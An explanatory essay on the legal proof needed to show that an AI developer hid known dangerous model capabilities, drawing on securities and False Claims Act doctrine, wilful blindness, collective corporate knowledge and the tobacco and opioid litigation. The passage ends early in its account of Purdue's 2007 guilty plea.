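# How investigators could establish that an AI developer concealed known dangerous capabilities

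## What an investigator would have to prove

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks unaided or giving real help with a biological weapon. A structured test of this kind, with recorded tasks, settings and scores, is called an evaluation. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, the tests and the safeguards. Most large developers have also published a safety framework, which specifies which test results trigger which safeguards.

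The developer runs the tests, holds the results and writes the public account of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the state governor's request, notes that the leading labs have the fullest picture of their models' capabilities and risks. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that safety claims are largely checked by the companies themselves or by outside evaluators under contract to test the finished product. Other outsiders can test a released model, but they rarely see earlier internal versions or worrying test results. So when a developer is suspected of hiding a dangerous capability it knew about, the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

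### The chain of proof

US law has no general offence of hiding what an AI model can do. An investigator has to fit the facts into an existing claim: securities fraud if the company misled investors, a false claim if it misled a government customer, a false statement to a federal agency, or a breach of California's recent ban on false safety statements by large AI developers. The required proof varies by claim. Consumer-protection agencies, for instance, can often win a deception case without proving the company's knowledge or intent. But to show concealment, an investigator needs to prove five things, illustrated below with a hypothetical example.

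Suppose testers set a model loose on a simulated company network 200 times, and in nine of those runs it took the network over. Two months later the system card states that the model cannot carry out such an attack unaided. The investigator would have to show that:

1. The capability existed. Nine successes look like proof, unless the testers had left a password lying around in the network or a person nudged the model past the hard step. It also matters which version of the model they tested, and with what tools.
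2. Identified people knew of it, or took care not to know. A result in a log file that nobody opened is a poor basis for a fraud case. The investigator wants a name and a date.
3. The company made a false statement, or stayed silent when it had a duty to speak.
4. The matter was important to the people it misled. Lawyers call such a fact material.
5. The people responsible had a guilty state of mind, usually intent or recklessness. The legal term is scienter.

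An investigator would also have to establish the order of events. If the nine successes came a week after the company published the card, the card was wrong but nobody lied, and the question becomes why the company did not correct it.

Silence is harder to challenge than a false statement because companies have no general duty to disclose what they know. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners*, that pure silence cannot support a claim under the part of the main securities-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A duty to speak must come from a specific source, such as a statute, a contract or an earlier statement that needs correcting.

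The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, gave an example of the contract kind in a case against Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a contractor to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company agrees to supply the government with 91-octane gasoline, knowingly delivers 87, and sends monthly invoices that list only the quantity. The court reasoned that the invoices are false claims, even though every entry is accurate, so long as the octane level was material to the contract. An AI developer that promised a government customer to report dangerous test results, then billed without reporting them, would have a similar problem.

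Public promises are weaker than contracts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) collected developers' promises about notifying governments. Anthropic wrote that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed protections above ASL-2, one of the levels in the company's safety framework. Google DeepMind wrote that it "aims to share information" with appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed unmitigated material risk. Neither sentence creates much of a legal duty by itself. But if a company says it "will" notify the government, crosses its own threshold and tells nobody, an investigator can point to a public statement that its conduct contradicts. A statement that the company "aims to" share information would be much weaker evidence.

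Proving that the matter was important is probably the easiest part. In the SAIC case, the commission's contracting officers testified that they would not have awarded the contracts or paid the company if they had known about its conflicts of interest. Investors or regulators could give similar testimony about an AI model. A developer's own safety framework may be even stronger evidence, since a company that has listed network intrusion as a trigger for stricter safeguards will struggle to argue that a successful intrusion was unimportant.

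### Innocent explanations

A false system card can have an innocent explanation, and the most common may be error. Test scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability with tools, better prompts and repeated attempts. Testers who put in too little effort will honestly believe, and report, that the model is less capable than it is.

Courts find it hard to tell mistakes from lies, even with a full trial record. In the SAIC case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that some evidence supported the company's claim that it had made reasonable mistakes about what counted as a conflict. But several employees had admitted at trial that companies SAIC was advising meant to sell recycled radioactive material, and that the material would come under the commission's rules once it entered general commerce. The court held that a jury could infer knowledge from those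 admissions.

An investigator would also have to consider honest disagreement. Nine successes in 200 runs could mean that the model can do the job or that the simulated network was too easy to attack, and two competent researchers might disagree after reading the same logs. If whoever approved the system card sincerely believed the network was too easy, and had reasons for thinking so, the card may be a bad judgement but not a fraud. An investigator would check whether those reasons were written down before the release date or only after somebody complained, and whether the card disclosed the nine successes and discussed what they meant or left them out.

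Some secrecy is lawful and even desirable, such as withholding the exact steps by which a model broke into a network. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes the voluntary commitments that developers signed around the Seoul AI summit of 2024, which call for public transparency "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments also call for developers to share the sensitive details with trusted bodies, including their home governments. A vague public model card therefore fits the commitments if the developer also briefs the government frankly, but is harder to defend if it does not. Even when a developer has good reason to withhold a fact, that does not justify denying it.

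### Four ways to manage risk information

A company can avoid having a bad result on file without lying. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025), Ezell and Bucknall studied how tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical companies handled evidence of risk and sorted the practices into four types. They argue that AI developers may have incentives to use similar practices.

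The earliest of these is information generation, which means influencing what research happens and how. An AI developer could skip a biology test altogether, or stop trying to elicit a capability once the score was comfortably low. Information visibility concerns who can see the results, inside and outside the company. Perceived credibility is how much people trust the evidence. A developer might dismiss a worrying result as a fluke while presenting a reassuring one as rigorous. The last type, information acknowledgment, means avoiding or limiting any recognition of the risk. For example, people might see the results but never write down what they imply together.

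Much of this is legal, and some of it is ordinary management, since every company chooses which research to pay for. These practices matter to an investigator because each makes a different part of the case harder to prove. If the company never ran a test, there is no result from the time to show that the capability existed, although testers can go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, if the company kept one. If few people saw the results, it is hard to find anyone who knew enough to lie. If the company campaigned to make the evidence look weak, the documents from that campaign later resemble honest scientific doubt. If nobody acknowledged the risk, there is no memo to find. Whether a company that kept itself from learning of a danger can be held liable depends on what its people were thinking at the time.

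### States of mind

The law grades mental states. The table applies four of them to the network example.

| State of mind | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone should have known of the risk but did not | The developer never tested for network attacks, though a careful one would have |
| Recklessness | Someone knew of a serious and unjustified risk and ignored it | An executive heard that the model was getting into networks and approved the card without asking for the results |
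| Wilful blindness | Someone believed the fact was highly probable and acted deliberately to avoid confirming it | The executive heard the same thing and cancelled the remaining runs so that there would be nothing to report |
| Intent | Someone knew the truth and meant to mislead | The executive read about the nine successes and approved the false sentence anyway |

A developer can be liable for harm caused by its negligence, and following industry practice is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case over a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats went without one at the time, but the court found a breach of duty because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could find a developer negligent for skipping a cheap and obvious test, but that finding would not prove that the developer had concealed a known danger.

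The leading definition of wilful blindness comes from *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a US Supreme Court case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had an order to supply fryers for the American market. It bought a fryer made by its competitor SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It chose a model made for sale outside the US, which therefore had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell the lawyer about the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the fryer.

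The statute required knowledge, and the court ruled eight to one against Pentalpha even though the company said it had none. The majority held that a defendant is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Such a person "can almost be said to have actually known". The court held that a lower standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk, would not satisfy this statute.

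In AI, outside testers could play the part of the uninformed lawyer. A developer could hire respected testers without telling them about the internal run that had alarmed its own staff, and then publish their clean report. That would be strong evidence of deliberate avoidance. Failing to run a test is much weaker evidence on its own, because the investigator would still have to show that someone already thought the capability was probably there.

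Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter, thought the majority had stretched the word "knowledge" too far. *Willful Blindness and Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (Blackman, 2011) reproduces his objection that a person can see a "high probability" of infringement and still conclude that there is none. The objection has some force for AI, where researchers routinely work with probabilities. If a researcher puts the odds of a capability at 70%, investigates further and sincerely concludes that the model lacks it, the researcher has not lied. But the majority's test also requires deliberate avoidance, and this researcher investigated instead.

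The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) observed that the court had applied a criminal-law doctrine in a civil patent case, and that its definition of that doctrine could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Many civil fraud claims do not depend on the doctrine, because recklessness is enough. The False Claims Act, the statute in the SAIC case, covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as actual knowledge.

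One pattern fits none of these categories well. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, even though procedures were formally correct. In an organisation like that, everyone has learned which questions not to ask, so there may be no executive who cancels the test.

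### When the knowledge is split among employees

Suppose the tester who saw the nine successes never read the draft system card, and the employee who wrote the card never opened the logs. The card is then false even though nobody lied. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) describes a similar case, in which one employee certifies to an agency that no conflict of interest exists, while a colleague knows of the conflict but not of the certificate. Under the ordinary rule, *respondeat superior*, a company is liable for an employee's wrongdoing if it was within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. That rule requires at least one guilty employee, and neither employee is guilty here.

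The most famous attempt to fill the gap is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a single teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The jury could also find that the bank had acted wilfully if its failure to file came from "flagrant organizational indifference". The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not escape liability just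 because no single employee knew everything.

Other courts have been wary of combining employees' knowledge. In the SAIC case, the trial judge gave the jury a similar instruction, and the D.C. Circuit threw out the False Claims Act verdict because of it. It held that a plaintiff cannot prove a guilty mind by combining "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who may never have spoken to one another. When prosecutors charged the utility Pacific Gas and Electric with wilfully violating pipeline safety law, they told the grand jury that it could consider the actions of all the employees together. A judge let the indictment stand in 2015. But the trial jury was told that it could find wilfulness only if a particular employee had acted wilfully.

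Nyquist and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, argue that even the Bank of New England decision rests on what one employee knew and did. A former teller testified that head teller Patricia Murphy knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately did not file because he was "a good customer". That is a fair point, but the testimony does not explain the whole verdict, because it concerned only one of 31 occasions and the same jury acquitted Murphy of aiding the offence. The appeals court also relied on a memo to all branch managers and head tellers, a branch manual, an auditor's conversation with the head tellers, and staff gossip that McDonough was a bookie. The court said that, given so much suspicion, a jury could treat the bank's failure even to ask about the withdrawals as flagrant indifference.

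US Justice Department policy currently favours the critics. Nyquist and colleagues report that in December 2025 two senior officials said prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only when they could also charge an individual, and that one specifically disliked relying on knowledge diffused through an organisation. An investigator of an AI developer would therefore do well to look for a person who put the separate facts together, starting with whoever had both the test results and the draft card in the launch review.

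Courts are reluctant to let a company protect itself by deliberately keeping employees who know about a problem away from those who sign its statements. But AI developers have a real security reason to restrict access to results about weapons or hacking, so separating two teams proves little on its own. An investigator would need evidence that the restrictions also kept the results from people who had clearance and needed them to write an accurate model card.

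In the Bank of New England case, the First Circuit noted that direct evidence rarely shows state of mind and that juries usually infer it. They may consider later conduct when they do. The bank learned in August 1984 that law-enforcement agencies were investigating McDonough's withdrawals, and the government used the bank's inaction over the following months as evidence of its earlier attitude. A developer's response when someone points out an error in a system card could likewise be evidence of its earlier state of mind.

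### Standards of proof

The standard of proof depends on the kind of case. Most civil suits require a preponderance of the evidence, which means a claim must be more likely true than not. The D.C. Circuit applied that standard in the SAIC case. Many states require clear and convincing evidence, a higher bar, to prove common-law fraud, and California requires it for punitive damages in cases of fraud or malice. Criminal prosecutors must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, so emails that are enough to win a civil suit might not be enough for a conviction.

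Courts apply the standard of proof to each element separately, but someone outside court who wants to know how likely the whole story is should consider the parts together. If each of the five parts had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. In practice they are not independent (an email that proves knowledge often helps to prove intent), but a doubtful part still makes the case weaker than it sounds.

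### Getting the records, and losing them

Investigators mostly get internal records through legal compulsion. Before anyone files a lawsuit, an agency can issue a civil investigative demand, which is a compulsory request for documents or testimony. Grand juries and parties to a lawsuit can use subpoenas, which can also reach third parties such as an outside evaluator. Once a lawsuit is under way, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath in a process called discovery. But private investors suing under federal securities law generally can't get discovery until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. They must therefore allege specific facts about the company's state of mind before they can see its files, which is one reason leaked documents and insiders matter so much.

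A company must stop deleting relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit or an investigation, which is known as a legal hold. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019), a widely used guide for lawyers, says the duty begins when a company has notice of a "credible probability" of litigation, and warns companies to deal with automatic deletion. The company must make reasonable and proportionate efforts to preserve records, but it need not keep every file. At an AI developer, the relevant material would include model checkpoints and step-by-step transcripts of individual runs. Both can take up a lot of storage, so a company may have ordinary reasons to delete them on a schedule until the hold begins.

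Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications it had with its lawyers to get legal advice. It protects the communication and not the underlying facts, so emailing a test result to the legal department does not make the result privileged. Tests that lawyers order to prepare for a lawsuit can have separate protection, which gives a company some reason to put lawyers in charge of research that could embarrass it. The crime-fraud exception removes the privilege if the company used its lawyers' services to further a crime or fraud.

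Spoliation is the loss of evidence that a party should have preserved. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic records in federal civil cases. It applies when a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the damage. The severe penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the missing records were unfavourable or entering judgment against the party, require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime. An investigator who finds that the test logs are gone therefore has to prove the intent behind the deletion as well as the intent to conceal the capabilities.

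## Tobacco: internal research, lawyers and destroyed files

Smokers began suing American cigarette makers in the 1950s, and for about forty years the companies paid them nothing. The industry began to lose only after outsiders obtained its internal files, first through leaks and then through court orders. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) describe the search for those files in detail in *Decades of Deceit*. They represented Minnesota against the industry and write as advocates, but they cite the archived documents page by page, and readers can check many of their figures against court opinions.

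### Suits without documents

In *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, tried in 1960, a jury rejected a claim over a smoker's lung cancer. The trial judge thought the jurors had considered only whether smoking caused the cancer. The appeals court upheld the verdict and said a manufacturer is not an insurer "against the unknowable".

Reynolds's files already held a 1953 survey of cancer research by one of its scientists, Claude Teague, who wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco (BAT), toured the American industry and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Ciresi and colleagues seem too confident in saying that such papers would surely have changed the Lartigue verdict, because Teague was reviewing published studies, which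 the plaintiff could have shown the jury anyway. His survey would have helped the plaintiff much more in showing that Reynolds could have foreseen the danger.

In 1970 David Hardy, an outside lawyer for the industry, warned Brown & Williamson's general counsel that evidence of "actual knowledge" of smoking's dangers could support punitive damages. The companies resisted nearly every request for documents, which also made the suits very expensive. A lawyer for Reynolds wrote in 1988 that the company had won its cases by making the opposing lawyers spend all their money.

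Plaintiffs made their first real progress in New Jersey in the 1980s, when the court in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* forced the companies to release thousands of internal pages. In a companion case, *Haines*, Judge H. Lee Sarokin privately read some of the papers the companies were withholding as privileged. In 1992 he found enough evidence of fraud to order their release. An appeals court threw out his order on procedural grounds. It also removed him from the case because he had written that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". The plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw the next year, citing the cost.

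### The leaked papers and Jeffrey Wigand

Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, BAT's American affiliate. In 1994 he made public thousands of pages of the two companies' papers (about 4,000 by Ciresi and colleagues' count, about 8,000 by another). In a 1963 document, Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. The company said that Williams had stolen the papers and that many were privileged. It went to court to get them back, but a California judge let the University of California keep its copies.

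Williams had copied documents that he came across at work and found interesting, so nobody could tell from them how typical they were. But they gave later plaintiffs names, dates and projects to ask about.

Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's head of research and development until the company fired him in 1993. He testified in 1995 for Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry, and CBS broadcast an interview with him in early 1996. Wigand said that the chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had privately described cigarettes as a way to deliver nicotine. Sandefur had told Congress under oath in 1994 that he did not believe nicotine was addictive. Wigand also testified that a company lawyer had edited the minutes of a scientific meeting to remove discussion of a safer cigarette.

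Brown & Williamson called Wigand a liar and sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement, at a time when whistleblowers like him had little legal protection. It also had investigators compile a dossier on his private life. The company dropped the suit in 1997 during settlement talks with the states. Wigand was valuable because he could describe conversations that nobody had written down, but a jury would have had to decide whether to believe him.

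### Minnesota opens the files

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the industry in August 1994. The companies offered to hand over only what they had already produced in other cases, and the state refused. Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages before 1994 and produced more than four million in the Minnesota case. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million. Ciresi and colleagues put the total from all defendants at about 35 million pages. *State Ex Rel. Humphrey v. Philip Morris Inc* (Toussaint, 2000), a decision written by the chief judge of the state's appeals court, gives the companies' own figure of more than 33 million.

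The state had to fight for the documents. Industry lawyers claimed not to know what it meant by "addictive" or "safer cigarettes". The state then sought the indexes, databases the lawyers had built to keep track of their clients' documents. The companies argued that choosing what to index had been confidential legal work. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ordered them to hand over only the objective entries, such as each document's author, date, recipient and title. That dispute alone took sixteen months and eight orders, but afterwards the state knew which documents existed and could ask for them by name. An investigator of an AI developer should likewise ask for the list of test runs before arguing over any single run.

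The hardest fight was over privilege, which the companies eventually claimed to withhold about 230,000 documents, totalling more than a million pages. In May 1997 Fitzpatrick ruled that the state had made a preliminary showing under the crime-fraud exception to privilege. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*, he cautioned that he had not concluded that anyone had committed a crime or fraud.

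Fitzpatrick calculated that spending even five minutes on each withheld document to decide whether to release it would take 12,500 hours, and the companies were then withholding only about 150,000. He adopted 14 categories that the plaintiffs had proposed, and the companies had to sort the withheld documents into them. A special master, a lawyer appointed to help the court, then read a random sample from each category and recommended a ruling on the whole category. In February 1998 the special master upheld the privilege claims in ten categories and rejected them in the other four, which mainly covered scientific research, research projects run by lawyers, and the drafting of public statements. The court adopted his recommendations, and the companies had to release about 39,000 documents, roughly one in six of those withheld.

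The special master required the state to show that fraud was more likely than not, a higher standard than most courts apply to the exception. But he defined fraud broadly to include failing to do proper safety research and failing to warn customers about bad results. Under that definition, which other courts might not adopt, a court could open the legal files of a company that had avoided finding out what its product did.

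The companies complained that the state had picked out the worst documents. The special master replied that they had offered nothing from their own files to show that the selection was unrepresentative. The companies appealed up to the US Supreme Court, which refused on 6 April 1998 to block the release. The trial had begun in January, and the parties settled on 8 May, before the jury reached a verdict. Minnesota was to receive an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million.

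The settlement also kept open two public document depositories, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England. Congress had meanwhile subpoenaed the American companies' 37,000 formerly privileged documents and put all but 39 of them on the internet. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Tobacco Collections*, many later cases relied on the incriminating papers that Minnesota's lawyers had selected.

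### Lawyers and research

In January 1954 the leading cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. They promised to support research into smoking and health, and their joint body for funding it became the Council for Tobacco Research. An advisory board of scientists chose most of the council's grants, but industry lawyers chose a separate group of "special projects" because they were likely to help in lawsuits, in Congress and in publicity. If the council's scientific director disliked a proposal, the lawyers could pay for it as a "lawyers' special project" and claim privilege over the results. Fitzpatrick objected to companies advertising the research that helped them while claiming privilege for research that might not.

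Reynolds ran its own animal laboratory, known as the mouse house, from 1967 to 1970. Early tests suggested that smoke was giving the animals emphysema. In 1970 it closed the laboratory and fired 26 scientists, citing business reasons. A BAT memo from the time attributed the closure to a complaint from Philip Morris's president, and referred to a tacit agreement among the American companies not to do biological research in-house. The memo is second-hand evidence, since BAT was a different company. But Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's former head of research, confirmed under oath that such an understanding existed, and the special master found that the companies had not rebutted it.

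In a 1980 memo, William Dunn, a Philip Morris scientist, summarised the industry's traditional defence as "We within the industry are ignorant of any relationship between smoking and disease." He added that the company's lawyers had come to accept that it could do some biological research and still "plead ignorance". The memo would be strong evidence of wilful blindness as the Supreme Court later defined it.

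Some of the evidence about lawyers is weaker than it looks. In 1984 Philip Morris shut down a nicotine research programme and dismissed Victor DeNoble, the scientist who worked on it. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon noted in a document that nobody had found a record of the reason, but suggested that an unfavourable legal analysis of the programme had prompted the decision. The firm dated the dismissal to the spring and the letter containing the analysis to July, so the letter cannot have caused the dismissal, although lawyers may have given similar advice earlier.

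Companies also tried to bring scientific research under legal privilege by sending it through their legal departments. Reynolds claimed privilege over more than 2,500 research reports by its scientist Frank Colby, arguing that he had written them as a consultant to its lawyers. Colby testified that his analysis of smoking and health was mostly "channeled through the lawyers". The special master found that the companies had claimed privilege over thousands of scientific communications. The same issue has since come up in disputes over technology companies' habit of copying lawyers into ordinary emails.

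### What the companies knew and said about nicotine

The US Justice Department sued the tobacco industry in 1999 under RICO, a federal racketeering law that allows civil suits as well as prosecutions. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 she found that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes her ruling: "They suppressed research, they destroyed documents". The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, said neither the law nor the trial evidence supported the ruling.

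Kessler held that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately kept feasible, less hazardous designs off the market. But in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit largely upheld her findings of fraud, including that the companies had lied about whether nicotine was addictive and about controlling how much of it smokers received.

When the surgeon general declared nicotine addictive in 1988, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, issued a press release stating that such claims "contradict common sense". Eight years earlier, one of its employees had passed on a warning from industry lawyers that addiction was the most potent weapon a plaintiff could have. "We can't defend continued smoking as free choice if the person was 'addicted'," the employee wrote.

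That memo is better evidence of a motive for the denial than of anyone knowing it was false. The appeals court had stronger evidence that people knew. William Farone, a former Philip Morris scientist, testified that executives, scientists and marketing staff widely accepted that nicotine was the main cause of addiction to smoking. In 1991 Reynolds's research department reported, "We are basically in the nicotine business." Yet a Tobacco Institute vice president compared a smoker's attachment to that of a "chocoholic" on television.

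The evidence on controlling nicotine is more technical. Smokers absorb nicotine fairly slowly when it is chemically bound to acids in the smoke. When it is free, they absorb it quickly and feel a kick. Adding ammonia to tobacco makes the smoke less acidic and frees more of the nicotine. In 1973 Reynolds investigated why Marlboro was selling so well, found that Marlboro's smoke was consistently less acidic than that of its own brands, and concluded that Philip Morris was doing this deliberately. (Ciresi and colleagues date one quotation from this study to 1983, but its archive number matches a page they elsewhere date to 1973.) By 1989 Brown & Williamson was reporting internally that every American manufacturer except Liggett used ammonia technology in some of its cigarettes.

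In April 1994 Philip Morris's president told Congress that the company did not manipulate the level of nicotine in its cigarettes. Tobacco companies have said that they use ammonia compounds for flavour and processing. The president's statement could have been true in a narrow sense, because ammonia changes the form of nicotine without adding any. Kessler's finding was about the nicotine that cigarettes delivered to smokers, so this distinction did not affect it. An AI developer could make a similar statement by accurately reporting what a model did without tools when its testers had seen much more dangerous results with them.

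### The intent of a company

Fraud of this kind requires intent to deceive, and the companies argued in their *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants* that Kessler had wrongly based her finding of intent on their collective knowledge. The appeals court also doubted that a company could have intent when no employee had it, and said that a court must look at the officers and employees who made, ordered or approved a false statement. But it upheld the ruling because Kessler had also found intent by looking at those individuals.

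In a few instances Kessler had direct evidence of what an executive knew. Joseph Cullman, Philip Morris's president, denied in a 1971 television interview that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, although Wakeham had given him contrary information two years earlier. For most statements, Kessler had to infer what the executives knew. The D.C. Circuit said a court can infer this when company research repeatedly points to a conclusion, internal memos accept it, and the chief executive or another senior official then publicly states the opposite. The memos need not have gone to the person who made the statement. The court added that such widespread knowledge showed at least reckless disregard for the truth, which was enough.

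Written warnings from some insiders helped to establish concealment. William Kloepfer, the Tobacco Institute's head of public relations, wrote to its president that the industry's basic position might lead to a finding that it was "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

Altria Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) asked the Supreme Court whether a company could have intent to defraud without evidence that any particular individual had it. The court declined to hear the case. Later that year, the D.C. Circuit ruled in the SAIC case that plaintiffs could not establish a company's guilty state of mind by combining what different employees innocently knew. The two decisions are compatible because a court may infer that a senior official knew what nearly everyone around them knew, but may not treat the company as knowing something that no single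 person had put together.

### Lost emails and destroyed files

In October 1999 Kessler ordered the parties to preserve all potentially relevant records. Philip Morris and Altria kept deleting emails more than 60 days old every month for at least two years. Staff were supposed to print and keep the relevant ones, but at least eleven managers and officers did not, including a senior scientist and the senior vice president for corporate affairs. Philip Morris discovered the problem in February 2002, deleted more emails that month and the next, and did not tell the court until June.

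Kessler set out these facts in her 2004 sanctions ruling in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc.*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. She ordered the companies to pay $2.75 million, or $250,000 for each of the eleven, and barred anyone who had broken the retention policy from testifying. The government had also asked her to presume that Philip Morris had marketed cigarettes to young people and manipulated nicotine. She refused because nobody knew what the emails had contained and the presumption would have decided too much of the case. Philip Morris called the loss "inadvertent", according to *Philip Morris Fined for Deleting E-Mails* in Convenience Store News. Kessler found "reckless disregard and gross indifference". That finding would not justify the presumption under today's federal rules, which require a finding of intent.

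In Minnesota, American Tobacco received a harsher penalty for defying orders to hand over documents and answer questions about its research. Judge Fitzpatrick removed privilege from 1,114 documents, fined the company, and told jurors at the end of the trial that they could assume the missing information was unfavourable to the company.

The archives also contain discussions of deliberately destroying documents. Thomas Osdene, a director of research at Philip Morris, had a handwritten note in his files about shipping documents to a laboratory in Cologne, with an instruction to send important letters to his home, where he would "act on them and destroy". When Minnesota's lawyers asked him about it, he invoked his right against self-incrimination. At a meeting in 1986, BAT staff and lawyers discussed the chairman's concern that the company should not appear to adopt a destruction policy just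 as lawsuits became likely. Instead of a formal policy, they decided on a "spring clean" of loose papers at the research centre, which could include destroying earlier drafts. Neither the note nor the record of the meeting proves how much anyone destroyed. During the Minnesota trial, the industry lawyer David Bernick told reporters, including the Minnesota Daily, that there was no evidence of lawyers cleansing the files and that the documents on display had plainly survived.

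In 2002, Justice Geoffrey Eames of the Supreme Court of Victoria found that BAT's Australian subsidiary had destroyed thousands of documents under a so-called document retention policy to keep them from future plaintiffs. Rolah McCabe, who had lung cancer, was suing the company. Eames struck out its entire defence, and a jury awarded McCabe about A$700,000.

In December the state's Court of Appeal reversed the judgment. It held that a company may destroy documents before a lawsuit begins unless doing so is an attempt to pervert the course of justice or a contempt of court. It also rejected Eames's main findings about the company's purpose. Victoria's parliament responded in 2006 by making it a crime to destroy documents that are reasonably likely to be needed in future legal proceedings, if the aim is to prevent their use as evidence.

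Another Australian judge, Jim Curtis, considered the policy in *Mowbray* in 2006. IDM's *US Tobacco Ruling* quotes a judge asking why the company had sent lawyers rather than scientists to assess the value of research papers in a scientific library. Curtis concluded, "on the present state of the evidence", that the company had adopted the policy for the purpose of a fraud. Five years later, Australia's High Court barred him from hearing another case against the company because a reasonable observer might think he had already made up his mind. Sarokin had also been taken off a tobacco case because of what he had written about the industry's secrecy.

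### How far the comparison goes

Tobacco companies studied the same product for decades. A 1963 memo about nicotine was still relevant to a denial in 1994 because nicotine had not changed. AI developers often replace a model within months, so an executive accused of hiding a test result may truthfully say that it came from an earlier model. An investigator would have to match every document to a particular version and date. The pattern the D.C. Circuit identified, of repeated research and memos, would also be harder to find. In the example of a model that took over a simulated network in nine of 200 runs, the entire record might be one set of logs and a week of messages.

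By the time of Kessler's trial, independent researchers had spent half a century showing that cigarettes cause disease, so the government could concentrate on what the companies had known and said. Nobody will do comparable research on an AI model that only its developer ever ran.

The short timescale helps an investigator in some ways. Fewer people are likely to have handled the result, most of them will still be alive and able to remember it, and computers will have recorded the time of each run. But the Minnesota case took almost four years to reach a settlement, long enough for a developer to release and retire several models. Philip Morris lost its executives' emails because a routine deletion schedule kept running after a judge ordered the company to preserve them, and a developer could lose its test logs in the same way.

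## Opioids: sales notes, shipment data and deleted records

In 1996 Purdue Pharma, a private company owned by the Sackler family, began selling OxyContin, a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxycodone. Investigators had access to routine business records with no close equivalent in the tobacco cases. Purdue's sales representatives typed notes on their visits to doctors, and the companies that shipped the pills had to report the shipments to the federal government. Many of these records concerned diversion, the movement of legal drugs into illegal use.

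### The 2007 guilty plea

In May 2007 an affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead, a felony. In the *Agreed Statement of Facts* filed with the plea, the company admitted that certain supervisors and employees had marketed the drug as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. They did so from December 1995 until June 2001. (A later complaint by Massachusetts misquotes the end date as June 2000.)

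The most damaging passages pair a company document with a statement that contradicted it. Sales representatives told some doctors that abusers would find it hard to extract the oxycodone from a tablet for injection, but Purdue's own study had found that a simple method recovered about 68% of the oxycodone from a 10 mg tablet.

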